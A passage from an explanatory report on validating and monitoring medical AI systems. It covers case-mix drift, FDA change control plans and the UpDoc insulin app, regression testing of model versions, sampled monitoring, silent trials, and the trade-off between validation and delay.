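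Accuracy can fall even if the software stays the same. Suppose a system is right on 97% of ordinary prescription requests and 70% of high-risk ones. If high-risk requests rise from 2% to 10% of the total, perhaps because a heart clinic joins the service, overall accuracy falls from 96.5% to 94.3%, and wrong decisions rise from about 35 to 57 per 1,000 requests.

When guidelines or laws change, a system that keeps giving the old advice will still appear accurate until someone updates the labels used to score it.

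### Change control plans and regression tests

US manufacturers normally need a new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them agree with the FDA in advance on some changes and the tests each must pass. The FDA (2025) approved such a plan when it cleared UpDoc.

UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change: default settings, newly approved insulins, some extra dosing features, the user interface, and new ways to enter data. None of these mentions replacing a language model. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, every update must pass all its regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. The dosing logic must also stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

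Ordinary code can reasonably be required to pass every test, but even a very accurate language model would usually get at least one case wrong in a long test. Developers therefore need another way to compare versions. For example, they could run an old and a new version on the same 500 cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 440 | 20 | 460 |
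| Old version wrong | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 465 | 35 | 500 |

Accuracy has risen from 92% to 93%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 20 cases that only the new version got wrong are more informative. If one of them involves renewing a dangerous drug, the developer should not release the update just because the average improved. When the answers are simple decisions such as "renew" or "escalate", three experts could re-examine all 45 changed cases in about 45 hours of combined work, at 20 minutes per judgement.

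The choice of cases determines what such a test can detect. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes how an independent developer checked whether Claude Opus 5.5 was getting worse after its release. He screened 2,336 questions and found that the model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, so he ran a fixed set of 78 less predictable questions every day. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days and 57.1% in the last ten, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test was too small to rule out a drop of up to about five points.

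Dropping the questions a model always gets right makes sense for detecting a small change in average performance. But a hospital should keep any that involve serious harm, because a new failure on one of them would be the most important thing the test could find.

### Monitoring by sample

Testing on a fixed set of cases cannot reveal a change in the patients, so hospitals also need to check decisions from ordinary use. For example, if experts review 100 random decisions a month and normally disagree with 3% of them, the hospital might investigate whenever they disagree with seven or more.

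If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the disagreement rate doubles to 6%, the hospital has a 39% chance of noticing in any one month, so detection takes about two and a half months on average. A harm that occurs once in 5,000 cases would appear in the sample only about once every four years, so monitoring also needs incident reports and extra checks on high-risk decisions.

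### Narrow scope, and what UpDoc left out

Giving an AI system less to decide is the surest way to shorten its validation. With UpDoc, for example, which is for adults with type 2 diabetes, a clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice, by text or through a connected meter, and the software calculates the next dose from those rules.

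By default, a dose cannot change by more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The lock does not depend on a model recognising which unfamiliar symptoms are dangerous.

The company's summary for the FDA states that "no clinical testing was performed". The evidence consisted of software, cybersecurity and usability tests, plus a comparison with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. Relying on these tests is defensible for the arithmetic, which engineers can test exhaustively, but less reassuring for the conversation, because a correct formula will give a dangerous dose if the app mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty".

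Shrestha (2026), in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, makes the same point about missed symptoms and wrong units. He also notes that the public FDA record does not identify any language model, although the company has described using several. Recording patients with different accents and checking what the app writes down would be a fairly easy test, because each statement has a known meaning.

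The 85-day review also came at the end of a longer process. Stanford researchers ran a randomised trial of voice-based AI for managing insulin from March 2021 to December 2022 and published the results a year later. UpDoc announced its first health system deployments in June 2026, more than five years after that trial began.

### Other ways to go faster

In a silent trial, a system runs on real cases as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its output, so it cannot anchor their decisions or affect care. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) explains that such a trial can test local performance and whether the system fits into the hospital's existing work. Silent trials are especially useful for updates, because a hospital can run the new version silently while the old one stays in use.

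*AI as an intervention* recommends running silent trials before expensive randomised ones. Because nobody acts on the AI's advice in a silent trial, it cannot replace a randomised one. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found large differences in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure.

Reusable case sets save the most time after the first validation. Every later test can reuse the labels that took 1,000 hours to produce, and a new version can run on the same cases in an afternoon. The developer has to keep some cases secret, replace old ones and avoid repeatedly adjusting the system just to pass the test. Automated grading reduces the hours experts spend on routine marking, but they still have to check the grader on each new model.

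Staged release lets some patients use the system while evidence accumulates, but it can be slow. Utah's first pilot was still in its opening stage after seven months. None of these methods makes a slow disease appear sooner, so they would have done little to shorten MASAI's two-year wait for interval cancers.

Freezing the model version throughout a study keeps the evidence relevant to the system in use. But o1-preview was available on Microsoft's service for less than 11 months, too short for a two-year trial. Hospitals that need a version for longer can use a model whose weights they can download and keep, or negotiate guaranteed access.

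### What delay costs

Delaying deployment to validate a system can also harm patients. Brodeur and colleagues argue that AI could reduce the harm from wrong diagnoses, late diagnoses and lack of access to doctors. If a system would prevent ten serious injuries a month, each month of testing before deployment leaves ten people injured who might have been spared.

MASAI shows why the effect of waiting for validation is hard to estimate in advance. In a programme that screens a million women, the trial's best estimate implies about 210 fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval runs from about 620 fewer to 320 more. People who wanted to introduce AI in 2021 could not have known which end of that range was closer to the truth.

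Delaying approval also does not stop people from using AI. Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* cites a March 2026 survey of 1,700 American doctors, 35% of whom used generative AI for direct patient care. If a carefully tested product arrives late, some doctors will keep using a general chatbot that nobody has validated for patient care.

Extensive testing is not the norm either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that most of the 258 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2025 came through routes that require no new clinical trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could find registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by early December 2025.

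The length of delay that is worthwhile depends partly on how long the system will be in use. Suppose a hospital will replace its system in three years, and the system has an 85% chance of preventing ten injuries a month and a 15% chance of causing 40 a month. A study would show whether it prevents injuries or causes them.

| Choice | Expected injuries prevented over 36 months |
|---|---|
| Launch now and never check | 90 |
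| Study for 6 months, then launch only if it works | 255 |
| Study for 30 months, then launch only if it works | 51 |
| Launch now and withdraw it after 3 months if it is harmful | 288 |

A six-month study is far better than launching without checks, but a 30-month study is worse, because little of the system's useful life remains afterwards. Launching with good monitoring does best in this example, but it would lead to 120 injuries if the system turned out to be harmful. A hospital may reasonably refuse that risk even when launching this way is better on average.

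The calculation also assumes that monitoring can reveal the harm within three months. If the harm takes two years to appear, as it can when a cancer is missed, neither monthly checks nor a six-month study will find it in time. Introducing the system for a random share of patients, and following all patients long enough for the harm to appear, limits the number exposed and provides a fair comparison.
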